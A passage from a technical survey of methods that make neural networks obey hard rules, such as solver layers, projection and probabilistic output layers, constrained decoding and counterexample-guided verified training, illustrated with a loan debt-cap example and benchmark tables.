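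The backward pass begins by reconstructing the correct sum. The gradient of the loss shows which of the five output bits are wrong, and the layer flips those bits to get the correct sum, 7. It then uses Z3 to check whether the eight bits from the network are compatible with a sum of 7. They are not, and Z3 returns an unsatisfiable core containing only two of the eight bits, the lowest bit of each digit. Both are 1, so both digits are odd, and two odd numbers cannot add up to 7.

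The layer now pushes these two bits towards 0 and gives the other six no gradient. This corrects the second digit from 5 to 4, but wrongly pushes the first from 3 to 2. If both changes took full effect, the sum would be 6. The core proves that the two bits cannot both be right, but it does not identify the wrong one. Training presumably still works because a 3 also appears in many other pairs. Whenever a sum is correct, the layer reinforces the bits the network read.

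A second version of the backward pass uses MaxSMT instead of cores. It fixes the sum at 7 and keeps the compatible set of bits with the greatest total confidence. In this example, dropping the lowest bit of either digit is enough, so Z3 drops the one with less confidence. If Z3 drops the second digit's bit, the update is entirely right, pushing that bit towards 0 and reinforcing the other seven. If it drops the first digit's bit, the update pushes the network towards 2 and 5, which also sum to 7.

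### The convergence theorem

Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues prove that training with the MaxSMT version approaches the best possible result if three conditions hold:

- The solver's inputs and outputs are all true-or-false values.
- The facts in each example allow only one answer, and each answer is compatible with only one set of facts.
- The set of possible networks is convex, their size is at most B, and the loss is convex and never steeper than M.

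After at least M²B²/ε² training steps, the expected loss is then within ε of the lowest that any network in the set can achieve. The second condition is key to the proof because, if only one set of facts is compatible with the label, the solver can recover it, and the update is the same as if someone had labelled the facts.

Digit addition does not meet the second condition, since 7 is both 3 + 4 and 2 + 5. Deep networks generally do not meet the third, because their loss is not convex in their weights. *Learning Modulo Theories* by Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues (2023), an earlier version of the same work, notes that in another task, solving equations, many sets of facts are compatible with each solution.

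The theorem need not hold for the core-based version even when all three conditions do. A conflict may have several cores, and only the bits in the core that Z3 returns receive a corrective gradient. If only one set of facts is compatible with the label, every misread bit contradicts the label by itself, so a minimal core contains a single misread bit. The layer corrects that bit and gives the others no gradient, whereas every bit would receive a gradient if the facts were labelled. Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest that this may have more in common with block coordinate descent, which adjusts one group of variables at a time.

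They nevertheless used the core-based version for all the training they report, because the MaxSMT version had no advantage on their tasks. The evidence that SMTLayer can be trained therefore comes from experiments.

### Results on images

The table shows the percentage of test cases each method solved. Scallop, a logic programming system that works with the probabilities of a network's readings, could not express the rules of the last three tasks. The figures for the conventional network, which has no solver, come from Fredrikson and colleagues.

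| Task | SMTLayer | SATNet | Scallop | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition, 10% of pairs in training | 98.1 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Digit addition, all pairs in training | 98.5 | 96.7 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| Algebra, one image per digit | 98.2 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 24.1 |
| Algebra, one image per equation | 25.4 | 18.6 | 21.3 | 25.4 |
| Liar's puzzle | 86.1 | 84.6 | – | 54.2 |
| Visual Sudoku, 10% of training data | 66.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
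| Visual Sudoku, all training data | 79.1 | 63.2 | – | 0.0 |

When the training data included all pairs of digits, even the conventional network could add, and the solver contributed almost nothing. The solver helped when the data were incomplete. In the 10% setting, the network trained only on pairs of the same digit, such as two threes, and the test used every pair. The conventional network scored 10.0%, which equals the share of pairs it had seen.

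Training on pairs of the same digit is easier for a system that already contains the rule for addition, because it removes the ambiguity between sums such as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5. The label for two threes is 6, and a network that reads every 3 the same way can reach 6 only by reading each one as a 3. Scallop also had the rule for addition but reached only 33.7%. Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues examined what the networks had learned and found that SMTLayer's network read about 99% of digits correctly, while Scallop's read about half correctly.

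In the two algebra tasks, the solver applied the correct rule, but accuracy depended heavily on the network in front of it. The system had to find x in a pictured equation of the form ax + b = c. In the training equations, a and b were always the same digit and x was always odd. SMTLayer solved 98.2% of new equations when the network received each digit as a separate image, but only 25.4%, no more than the conventional network, when it received the whole equation as a single image. Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues explain that the network had learned the patterns in the training equations and could not separate the individual digits from them.

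SMTLayer scored 79.1% on visual Sudoku, well above SATNet's 63.2%, but it was given the rules that SATNet had to learn. SATNet's figure, however, is the original one, which benefited from the leaked labels. SMTLayer avoided the leak by starting with the sorting method of Topan and colleagues.

One pass through the full Sudoku training data took 1,199 seconds with SMTLayer, whose solver cannot use the GPU, and 86.5 seconds with SATNet. However, SMTLayer needed only 5 passes after the sorting stage, while SATNet needed 100. Excluding the sorting stage, training took about 1.7 hours with SMTLayer and 2.4 hours with SATNet. SMTLayer also has to run its solver for every prediction after training, unlike layers that restrict outputs without a solver.

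### Text Sudoku

Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues also compared several methods on Sudoku puzzles in text form, where there are no images to misread.

| Method | Use of the rules | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 alone | Given, applied to every puzzle | 100% |
| SATNet | Learned from examples | 98.3% |
| Semantic strengthening | Given, but used only in training | 28.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on 1 million puzzles | Learned from examples | 14.3% |

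Semantic strengthening, a relative of semantic loss, used the correct rules throughout training, but the finished network solved just over a quarter of the puzzles. Z3 solved all of them, at about 0.05 seconds each. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the figures for SATNet and semantic strengthening come from their own papers, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain so large a gap. For Sudoku at least, keeping the rules in the finished system is far more reliable than training a network on them and then removing them.

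The language model GPT-2 XL improved with more attempts, reaching 66.1% with 100 attempts per puzzle. The model dates from 2019, so these figures don't indicate what current models can do. They do show why a checker is useful, since only checking the attempts against the rules can identify the correct one.

### Correct reasoning from misread facts

When the last layer is an exact solver, every answer it returns obeys the formula, given the facts the network passed to it. In this limited sense, the system is compliant by construction. SATNet lacks this guarantee because it learns its rules and solves them approximately.

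The guarantee does not protect against the network misreading the facts. Suppose a firm has earnings of 10 million and debt of 22 million. In binary, 22 is 10110, and misreading only the first bit turns it into 00110, which is 6. The solver then permits a loan of 24 million, because 6 + 24 = 30, which is within the cap of 30 million. The formula holds for the figures the solver received, but the firm's real debt rises to 46 million, more than 50% above the cap.

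A solver can expose a misreading only if the misreading contradicts the rules. If a Sudoku row contains two fives, at least one is wrong, but any two digits have a sum, and a debt of 6 million is plausible. Even a contradiction may not reveal the right answer. Topan and colleagues changed one given digit in each text Sudoku and ran SATNet on the result. It found the original solution for 3.2% of the boards that were still solvable and for none of the others.

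Small error rates also compound. If a network reads each figure correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads 20 figures all correctly only about 82% of the time. A verifier cannot easily rule out such errors, because proving that the network always reads a 4 as a 4 would require a formula that defines which images show a 4. Developers train a network because nobody can write that formula. They can measure the network's accuracy on labelled figures, but this gives them only a measured compliance rate for the whole system rather than a proof.

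SMTLayer also has an alternative forward pass, based on MaxSMT, that could make matters worse. Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues used it for all the tests in their table of image tasks. If the network's readings contradict the rules, this pass overrides the least confident readings until a solution exists. That is sensible in Sudoku, where the real puzzle always obeys the rules, and it may help explain how SMTLayer exceeded the supposed maximum of 74.7%.

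In a compliance check, the inputs may really contradict the rules. If a firm with earnings of 10 million already owes 35 million, no loan complies, and the system should refuse. The MaxSMT pass would change the least certain bits of the firm's accounts until a loan fit under the cap. The ordinary forward pass is safer because it returns only zeros, which the bank can treat as a refusal.

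## Output layers that cannot leave the permitted region, 2020 to 2026

The most direct way to make a network obey a rule is to end it with a layer that moves every forbidden output into the permitted region. Such a layer guarantees compliance by construction for every input that has a compliant output, and most of these layers, unlike SMTLayer, need no solver once the network is in use. But each layer handles only certain kinds of rule, and its corrections can erase the gradient that training needs.

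### Cutting a proposal back to the cap

The one-weight network from earlier outputs a loan of w × E for a firm with earnings E and no existing debt. At w = 3.06 and E = 10 million, the loan is 30.6 million. A final layer that outputs the smaller of this amount and 3E cuts the loan to 30 million, and does the same for any w above 3.

Suppose the loan officer in the training data lent this firm 28 million. The output is 2 million too high, but every w near 3.06 gives the same 30 million, so the slope of the loss in w is zero. Training leaves w at 3.06, although 2.8 would be right.

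The simplest fix is to train without the layer and add it afterwards. The loss then compares the model's output of 30.6 million with the officer's loan of 28 million, and w falls to 2.8. If the officer had lent 31 million, training would settle at w = 3.1 and the layer would cut the loan to 30 million.

Another repair keeps the layer during training but adds a penalty for the size of the cut. A penalty of (λ/2) × (w − 3)² has a slope of 0.06λ at w = 3.06, which pushes w down. This slope does not depend on the officer's figure, so by itself it brings w only to the edge of the permitted region. In a larger network, the shared weights are also changed by examples whose outputs the layer does not cut.

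A third option replaces the sharp cut with a smooth curve. If r is the raw output, the layer can set the debt ratio to 3 − ln(1 + e^(−r)), which is below 3 for every r. At r = 3 the ratio is 2.95 and the slope is 0.047, so training on the officer's figure can still lower the ratio. But the curve is almost flat for large r, and the ratio never reaches the 3.0 that the contract allows.

### A limit shared by several outputs

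When a rule limits several outputs together, a correction erases only part of the gradient. Suppose the network proposes a loan of 6 million and a credit line of 5 million for a firm with 8 million of room. The nearest compliant pair takes half of the 3 million excess from each, leaving 4.5 and 3.5 million. For a rule a · y ≤ c on the outputs y, the formula is

corrected y = y − a × max(a · y − c, 0) / ‖a‖²

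If the raw loan now rises by 0.1 million, the corrected loan rises by 0.05 million and the credit line falls by 0.05 million. The model can still learn how to divide the money, but it gets no signal that the total should be lower. With a single loan there is nothing to divide, so the cut makes the whole gradient zero.

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) extends this formula to several linear limits at once. The limits may depend on the input, as the firm's room does. Min and Azizan prove that a network with their layer can approximate, as closely as required, any function that obeys the limits. A layer that always lent nothing would also comply, but a network with that layer could not approximate every such function.

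HardNet's correction is quick to compute but does not always produce the nearest compliant point. If the loan has its own limit of 5 million, a proposed loan of 6 million and credit line of 1 million become 5 million and 2 million, because the layer preserves the total of 7 million, which was already acceptable. HardNet also cannot limit more quantities than the network has outputs. This network has two outputs, and the bank already limits the loan and the total, so the bank could not add a separate limit on the credit line.

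The guarantee does not cover firms already above their cap. A firm with earnings of 10 million and debt of 35 million has −5 million of room under the cap. HardNet would change a proposed loan of 2 million to −5 million without warning.

Some layers designed to enforce hard constraints offer a weaker guarantee. Min and Azizan list two, LinSATNet and DC3, that repeat a correction step and satisfy the constraints only in the limit, so a violation may remain if they stop after a fixed number of steps.

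### Labels in a hierarchy

*Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) introduced a layer for rules such as "every mortgage is a secured loan". The network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and a label applies if its score reaches a threshold. The layer replaces the score for "secured" with the larger of the scores for "secured" and "mortgage". The system can therefore never label a loan a mortgage without also labelling it secured, whatever the threshold.

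With this layer the gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the network scores "secured" at 0.1 and "mortgage" at 0.3, and the loan is secured on machinery, so "secured" is correct and "mortgage" is wrong. The layer replaces the "secured" score with the higher mortgage score, 0.3. Under the usual loss, the term that should raise "secured" now raises the mortgage score instead, and it outweighs the term that lowers it. The slope of the loss is −1.9 for "mortgage" and 0 for "secured", so training raises the mortgage score and leaves the network's "secured" score unchanged.

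Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the loss so that the score for "secured" can use the mortgage score only when the loan is a mortgage. The slopes become 1.4 for "mortgage" and −10 for "secured", both in the right direction. This change matters more in deep hierarchies. If a wrong label has the highest score and ten correct labels above it in the hierarchy, training with the usual loss lowers its score only if the score already exceeds 0.91.

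The method scored best on 17 of 20 datasets, most of them about gene functions. In a further test on eight of the gene datasets, the layer with its own loss always did best, and a correction added after training came last or tied for last. The largest gain was from 0.245 to 0.274 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A follow-up, *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), concludes that changing the layer makes no sense without also changing the training. *GHiML* (2026), which applies the layer to images of the seabed, still describes it as the predominant framework for such hierarchies.

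### Rules with alternatives

Suppose the loan agreement lets a firm exceed the debt ratio limit if its owners put in at least 10 million of new equity. The network now outputs both a loan and an amount of equity, and the rule is "ratio at most 3.0, or equity at least 10 million".

HardNet cannot handle this rule because the permitted region is not convex, meaning a straight line between two permitted points can leave it. A ratio of 3.0 with no new equity is permitted, and so is a ratio of 3.8 with 10 million in new equity. The midpoint, a ratio of 3.4 with 5 million in new equity, breaks the rule.

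Moving to the nearest permitted point now causes jumps. For a firm with earnings of 10 million and no debt, the network might propose a loan of 34 million and equity of 5.9 million. The layer can cut the loan by 4 million or raise the equity by 4.1 million, so it cuts the loan. If the proposed equity were 6.1 million, raising it would take only 3.9 million, and the loan would stay at 34 million. Increasing the proposed equity by 0.2 million therefore raises the final loan by 4 million, and the slopes on either side do not reflect this jump.

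*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by giving each alternative its own smooth transformation. One branch keeps the ratio below 3.0 and leaves the equity free, while the other keeps the equity above 10 million and leaves the ratio free. The system also learns a probability for each branch. Training weights each branch's loss by its probability, so gradient descent can improve both branches' outputs and the choice between them. After training, the system has to pick one branch, because an average of the two outputs could land in the forbidden area.

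One test used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes in 20 groups. The rule required the network to assign a high probability to one group, so the rule is a list of 20 alternatives, one for each group.

| Method | Outputs that obey the rule | Correct group | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 83.8% | 84.0% | 75.0% |
| DL2 | 85.8% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| Network designed for this hierarchy | 100% | 84.7% | 71.2% |
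| MultiplexNet | 100% | 85.4% | 74.4% |

MultiplexNet's guarantee lowered class accuracy by 0.6 points compared with training on data alone. But since every output obeys the rule and the group is correct in 85.4% of cases, the network assigns high confidence to the wrong group in the other 14.6%.

MultiplexNet accepts any rule that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Hoernle and colleagues propose using a solver such as Z3 to rewrite the rule as a list of alternatives before training. For a contract with 20 clauses that each offer two options, the list would contain 2²⁰ alternatives, so the layer would need about a million branches.

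The disjunctive refinement layer of Stoian and Giunchiglia accepts the same kind of formula. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) applies the layer to programs that generate artificial data tables, such as fictitious loan records for testing software. Earlier methods either rejected rows that broke a rule or used a layer that could handle only linear inequalities without "or". The new layer can confine the rows to a region that is not convex, even one made of separate pieces.

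### Removing forbidden answers from a probability distribution

An alternative to moving a forbidden answer is to make it impossible before the system chooses. In the earlier example, where exactly one of two labels must apply, "secured" alone had a probability of 0.56 and "unsecured" alone 0.06. Semantic loss trains the network to raise their sum, 0.62. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, instead divide by it:

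p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's probability for the answer y, c is 1 if y obeys the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z is the sum of q × c over all answers. "Secured" now has probability 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.90, and "unsecured" has 0.10. "Both" and "neither" have probability exactly 0, so the system cannot output them.

The layer has a true gradient, which moves the network toward the labels in the data. If the loan is unsecured, the loss is −ln(0.06 / 0.62). Its slope is 5.6 with respect to the network's probability of "secured" and −4.3 with respect to that of "unsecured", so training lowers the first probability and raises the second. Semantic loss alone would not do this.

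Z is a weighted model count, so this method also needs a compiled circuit. Ahmed and colleagues multiply this circuit by a second one for the network's probabilities, which can represent correlations between labels. Prediction time is proportional to the size of the combined circuit.

Their layer works with labels, but the debt cap limits an amount. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt et al., 2025) handles rules with arithmetic by replacing the sum over permitted answers with an integral over the permitted region. If a network gives ratios up to 3.0 a total probability of 0.7, such a layer rules out everything above 3.0 and divides the probabilities of the permitted ratios by 0.7 so that they total 1. Cutting higher ratios down to 3.0 would instead put the remaining 0.3 exactly at the cap.

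### Correcting labels one at a time

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids the sum over all answers by assigning the labels in a fixed order. For each label, the layer computes which values the earlier choices still permit and picks the most probable one.

This could leave the layer with no permitted choice. Suppose large loans must be secured by property, and firms in one sector cannot pledge property. If the layer chose "large" for such a firm, no permitted security would remain. CASPER therefore combines the rules before training to derive the unstated rule that firms in this sector can have only small loans. The number of derived rules can grow exponentially when many labels depend on each other.

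When the most probable value is forbidden, the layer averages its probability with that of the most probable permitted value, then separates the two by a small margin in favour of the permitted one. Suppose the security must be property, but the network gives property a probability of 0.3, equipment 0.5 and no security 0.2. With a margin of 0.01, the layer changes property to 0.405 and equipment to 0.395. This removes the gradient for the difference between the two original probabilities, which is what the network got wrong. A penalty on the distance between the original and corrected probabilities restores that gradient, so training raises property's probability from 0.3 and lowers equipment's from 0.5.

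Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on maps from a computer game, where a network had to mark the lowest-weight path from one corner to the other. The rule required only that the marked squares form a connected path to the goal. A method timed out if it needed more than 5 seconds per training example.

| Method | Valid paths, 12 × 12 | Cheapest paths, 12 × 12 | Valid paths, 30 × 30 | Cheapest paths, 30 × 30 |
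|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CCN+, an earlier constraint layer | 100% | 74.2% | Timed out | Timed out |
| CASPER, training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| CASPER, added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER, throughout | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

On the large maps, every path was valid, but almost 88% did not have the lowest possible cost. Black-box differentiation found a lowest-cost path for 94.0% of maps of this kind and size. The comparison is unequal, because in black-box differentiation a solver does the optimisation and the network only estimates costs, but it shows that a guarantee of validity is weak evidence of quality.

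Training through the layer produced minimum-weight paths less than one percentage point more often than adding the layer after training, so the lost gradient hardly mattered here. Removing the layer after training removed the benefit. The layer provides the guarantee, and the network does not learn to comply without it.

The semantic probabilistic layer timed out on both map sizes. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate their layer with maps from the same game, so the timeouts may partly come from how Konathala and colleagues wrote the rule. Their rule describes a walk step by step and lets it revisit squares, and they remove any loops before scoring the path.

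CASPER also trains faster than the semantic probabilistic layer. In a task where the predicted sum of a row of handwritten digits had to match the predicted digits, one pass through the training data took CASPER 1.5 seconds for 2 digits and 240 seconds for 1,024. The semantic probabilistic layer took 4.1 seconds for 2 digits and timed out at 16. At 1,024 digits, however, a network that reads 99.5% of digits correctly gets the whole row right only about 0.6% of the time, so its answer will usually be wrong even when it is consistent.

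### Limits inside the network

*SMILE* (Francobaldi, 2026) places the restriction one layer earlier. In most networks, the last layer only multiplies and adds, and its input is a list of numbers from the much larger body of the network. Two small extra networks predict a lower and an upper limit for each of these numbers, and the system clips any number that falls outside its limits.

Suppose the body of the network passes one number, limited to between 1 and 4, to the last layer, which multiplies it by 0.8 to get the debt ratio. The ratio could then reach 3.2, so the method lowers the weight to 0.75, which gives a maximum of 3.0. In general, an optimiser searches for an input and a set of numbers within their limits that together break the rule. It doesn't need to examine the body, however large, because the last layer only receives numbers within the limits. But if the body never produces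 a 4, the lower weight restricts the ratio more than necessary.

The guarantee of compliance comes from a final check that finds no violation, not from the clipping alone. The method therefore belongs to the third grade of assurance, a trained network with a proof. If violations remain when the process ends, the method returns an upper bound on their size instead.

### Rules that compare inputs

A rule suits an output layer if it limits one output given its own input and belongs to a class of formulas that the layer can compile or project onto. These are hierarchies and other logical rules that stay compact after compilation for labels, and mostly linear inequalities for amounts. A limit on interest payments is linear if the interest rate is an input, but not if the network sets both the rate and the loan amount, because the rule then contains their product.

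These layers cannot enforce rules that compare outputs for different inputs. Suppose two firms differ only in the sex of their owner, and the network offers one 5 million and the other 6 million. Both offers respect the debt cap, and a layer that processes one firm at a time cannot detect the unequal treatment. For the same reason, it cannot enforce monotonicity, such as the rule that higher earnings must never reduce a firm's loan.

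Designers can build some of these rules into the rest of the network. If the owner's sex is not an input, two firms that differ only in this respect always get the same offer, although other inputs may still reveal the owner's sex. Special architectures can enforce monotonicity.

Francobaldi calls these rules relational and found that the first version of SMiLE was inadequate for them. For each pair of firms, the optimiser could choose numbers at opposite ends of their limits, which made the difference in treatment look large. The last layer could remove this difference only by giving almost every firm the same output. The relational version therefore also adjusts the small networks that set the limits.

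Some comparative rules cannot hold everywhere. If a classifier must give any two similar inputs the same label, it must give all inputs the same label, because any boundary between two labels has similar inputs on both sides. Francobaldi's framework also does not cover rules about whole populations, such as equal approval rates for two groups.

### Language models and free text

These layers can work with a language model if its output has a fixed structure. Konathala and colleagues applied CASPER to a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B that fills in Sudoku boards by outputting one digit per cell. The model got 65.3% of boards right, compared with about 25% for two approximate methods that do not guarantee compliance.

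The corresponding technique for text is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest, much as a semantic probabilistic layer does for whole answers. Konathala and colleagues cite Ctrl-G, a system for controlling generated text, as an application of the same principle.

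The program that blocks tokens must check whether each token still allows a valid completion. Suppose a loan amount must be a whole number of millions from 12 to 30, and the model writes it digit by digit. The program must block 4 as the first digit, because 4 is too low and 40 is too high. After a 3, it can allow only a 0. When a document contains many linked figures, an SMT solver could check whether any completion still satisfies the formula, but this might take a query for every candidate token.

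Such a guarantee covers only the parts of the text that the formula describes. A model could enter a compliant loan of 8 million in the amount field and then use the covering letter to promise the firm another 5 million next month. To block such promises, the formula would have to describe every way of wording them.

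## Alternating training with solver checks, 2022 to 2026

A solver with no gradient can still supply training data. When a verifier finds an input for which a network breaks a rule, a program can correct the output, add the corrected example to the training data and train the network again. Training and checking alternate until the verifier finds no violation. This loop is usually called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Researchers first used it to write computer programs, and *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) traces its use on neural networks to NeVer, a tool from 2011. The loop can enforce some rules that output layers cannot, but nobody knows in advance how many rounds it will take, or whether it will end.

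### Why the loop may never end

Take the one-weight network that lends w × E, and firms with earnings of 10 million and debt between 20 and 25 million. The training data contain a single loan of 9 million, so training gives w = 0.9. The verifier searches for a debt at which the total exceeds the cap of 30 million and returns 25 million, where the total is 34 million. The largest compliant loan for this firm is 5 million, so the program adds that loan to the data. Training on both examples with the squared error settles on their average, 7 million, which still breaks the cap. If the verifier returns the same firm every time, the loan in millions after n rounds is

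(9 + 5n) / (n + 1) = 5 + 4 / (n + 1)

This is above 5 for every n, so the loop never ends, although w = 0.5 obeys the rule for every firm in the region.

If the corrected loan is set at 4.9 million to leave a small safety margin, the network complies after 40 rounds. Adding 20 copies of each corrected example cuts this to two rounds. Published systems do something similar by sampling extra points around each counterexample.

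If the loop ends, the verifier's last result was "unsatisfiable", which proves that the network obeys the rule, provided the verifier is sound. A loop that doesn't end wastes computing time but doesn't certify a network that breaks the rule.

Correcting one counterexample can create another because the same weights determine the output for every input. Suppose the bank also promises at least 6 million to any firm with earnings of 10 million and debt of 20 million. At w = 0.7, the network meets this minimum but exceeds the cap for firms with more debt. Lowering w to 0.5 fixes the cap violation but breaks the promise. No value of w satisfies both rules, so this loop can never succeed. A larger network that also receives the firm's debt could satisfy both, for example by lending 3E − D. But retraining it on one firm would still change its loans to others, so the verifier has to recheck every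 rule after each round of training.

### Ouroboros

Wei and colleagues built Ouroboros for small networks inside databases and operating systems. They tested it on five applications:

- A database index predicts where a record is stored. It must be within 1,000 positions of the right place for every possible key, including keys that are not in the database.
- A memory manager predicts how long a program will need a block of memory. It must be within one category of the expected lifetime.
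- A query estimator predicts how many rows a database query will return. A narrower query must never get a higher estimate.
- A storage predictor estimates whether a disk request will be fast or slow. A longer queue must never lead to a faster prediction.
- A Bloom filter tests whether an item belongs to a set, and may raise false alarms for at most 2.5% of the items outside it.

The table compares Ouroboros with ordinary training and with a plain loop that adds only the counterexamples themselves. Accuracy is on ordinary test data.

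| Application | Hidden nodes | Training only | Plain loop | Ouroboros | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 1,000 and 100, in two networks | 34 s | 47 s | 47 s | – |
| Memory manager | 600 | 5 s | 175 s | 25 s | 86.0%, 87.6% |
| Query estimator | 500 | 19 s | 114 s | 43 s | 88.9%, 88.0% |
| Storage predictor | 600 | 3 s | 90 s | 47 s | 96.1%, 97.7% |
| Bloom filter | 100 | 1 s | Over 600 s | 474 s | 99.9%, 99.5% |

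Ouroboros saves time by collecting counterexamples from several parts of the region and sampling more points around them. It also tests each new network on old counterexamples before starting the slower verifier. The verifier, Neurify, computes bounds and is not an SMT solver. It starts with the rules that failed in the previous round and returns to the others once those pass.

The database index needed no counterexamples because its larger network passed the first check. The query estimator needed two rounds. Wei and colleagues also compared two ways of training a separate network for the index. Alternating training with solver checks produced a verified network in 4 hours, while training on a certified bound had not produced one after 24 hours. This is only one comparison, and it used their own version of the certified-bound method.

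A network that obeyed the rule was not always worth using. Verified training cut the neural Bloom filter's false alarm rate from 56.2% to 2.2%, but a conventional Bloom filter with a 2.0% rate needed a sixth of the memory and answered in 3 microseconds instead of 85.

### The Padova study

In 2024, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, tested the loop on a network for a household robot. The network receives 28 facts about a room, such as the distance to the closest child, and scores how appropriate eight actions would be. The data consist of 11,050 scenes with scores from human judges. Zavatteri and colleagues used two rules:

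- If a child is within 0.6 metres, no action may score lower than mopping the floor.
- Mopping within 0.6 metres of a person must never score higher than mopping within 0.6 metres of an animal.

The rule about people and animals compares two scenes, so output layers cannot enforce it. The verifier checks it using a query that contains two copies of the network with the same weights.

In each round, the optimiser Gurobi, used here in place of an SMT solver, returns up to 50 counterexamples. For each one, Gurobi finds the smallest change to the scores that satisfies the rule, measured by the sum of squared changes. If mopping scores 0.6 near a child and the only lower score is 0.4, the smallest change moves both to 0.5. The program then samples 20 points around each corrected example, keeps those that obey the rule and trains a new network from random weights.

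Zavatteri and colleagues tried five networks, with 54 to 100 hidden nodes, at three learning rates. All 15 runs for each rule ended with a proof.

| | Rule about children | Rule about people and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 16 to 65, median 23 | 2 to 136, median 7 |
| Longest run | 2.5 hours | 14.3 hours |
| Test error before the loop | 0.059 to 0.066 | 0.059 to 0.063 |
| Test error after the loop | 0.061 to 0.067 | 0.066 to 0.161 |

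Training usually took far longer than verification. In the longest run, verification took only 91 seconds. The main exception was a run with the largest network, where verification took 65% of the run's total time.

The run with 136 rounds added 118,480 examples to an original training set of 8,840, and the test error rose from 0.06 to 0.161. By then, most of the data came from scenes the verifier had selected. These scenes can be unrealistic because the formula limits each input separately. For example, it permits a room that contains no children but has a child half a metre away.

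The human judges' scores also conflicted with the rules. Only about 2% of the scenes had a child within 0.6 metres, and the judges' scores broke the rule for such scenes in three quarters of them. A network that reproduced the judges' scores perfectly would fail verification. Correcting this moves the network's scores away from the judges', but barely raises the average error because the rule applies to so few scenes.

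Seventeen of the 30 certified networks ended with an error of 0.066 or 0.067, regardless of their size, possibly because some of them gave almost the same scores to every scene. A network with constant scores trivially satisfies the rule about people and animals, so comparing the certified networks with one would be a useful check.

Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that the loop could run forever. They use learning theory to argue that it ends with high probability if the network is large enough, and leave a firmer guarantee for future work. Their argument concerns how many examples are needed, but even with enough examples, gradient descent may fail to find the right weights.

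### DeepSaDe

A solver can also set some of the weights. In *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023), Z3 sets the weights of the last layer, and gradient descent trains the layers before it. This is practical because the last layer only multiplies and adds, while a formula for the whole network would be too complex for the solver.

Suppose the earlier layers turn a firm's figures into one number, h, and the last layer sets the loan at u × h + v × E. The earnings, E, go directly to the last layer because the rule refers to them. The firms have no debt and earn between 9 and 10 million, and interval bound propagation shows that h is always between 0 and 4. With v = 2, the loan stays within 3E if u × h ≤ E. This limit is tightest when h = 4 and E = 9, so u can be at most 2.25.

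If u is 2 and gradient descent proposes 3, the program tries points along that step, starting with the furthest. It might reject 3, 2.75 and 2.5, then accept 2.25. If no point along the step satisfies the rule, Z3 solves a MaxSMT problem in a small box around the current weights. The solution must satisfy the rule, while each optional constraint requires a prediction to be close to its label. If the box contains no solution, the program randomly flips the signs of the last layer's gradient and searches in another direction.

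Gradient descent then updates the earlier layers, which can break the rule again. If h can now reach 4.4, a u of 2.25 is too large. The program therefore evaluates each network before this update and keeps the best one. That network is guaranteed to obey the rule for all inputs between the smallest and largest values in the training data.

The table compares DeepSaDe with networks trained without a solver. The comparison network for the digit task was not trained on the rule, while the others were trained with a loss that penalised violations. DeepSaDe's compliance was 100% on every task.

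| Task and rule | Compliance without solver | Result without solver | Result with DeepSaDe | Training time without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending: total within income, and at most 5% on going out | 93.5% | Error 30.5 | Error 38.4 | 227 s, 28 hours |
| Loans: refuse applicants with low income and no credit history | 100% | 80.2% correct | 80.0% correct | 45 s, 447 s |
| Music: songs by the Beatles are rock or pop | 99.97% | 82.5% correct | 80.1% correct | 101 s, 1.8 hours |
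| Labels for four digit images: their sum exceeds 10 | 88.0% | 23.9% fully correct | 6.6% fully correct | 54 minutes, 63 hours |
| Sushi preferences: a valid ranking | 100% | 4.1% fully correct | 11.1% fully correct | 298 s, 4.9 hours |

High compliance on test data again did not rule out violations nearby. The music network trained without a solver obeyed the rule in 99.97% of test cases, but Marabou found a nearby counterexample for 42% of the songs. On the sushi task, the network trained with semantic loss reached full compliance only when the penalty was so heavy that it predicted preferences worse than DeepSaDe did.

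DeepSaDe took 10 to about 450 times as long to train as the comparison networks, each with at most 114 nodes in its hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues argue that a week of training is acceptable for a guarantee in a self-driving car. That may be true of a small controller, but the network for the digit task took more than two and a half days to train and still lost most of its accuracy.

### Networks that serve as proofs

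Alternating training with solver checks works best when the network serves as a proof about another system. Nobody uses such a network for predictions, so training it to pass the check does not sacrifice predictive accuracy, and any network that passes is acceptable.

Suppose a cart always rolls back towards the centre of its track, at a speed equal to its distance x from the centre. It starts within 1 metre of the centre and must never be more than 2 metres away. The function B(x) = x² − 2 proves that the cart stays safe. B is at most −1 wherever the cart can start and above 2 wherever it is unsafe. To become unsafe, the cart would have to make B rise through 0, but whenever B is 0, it is falling at a rate of 4. Control engineers call such a function a barrier certificate. For a complicated system, a neural network can take the place of x² − 2.

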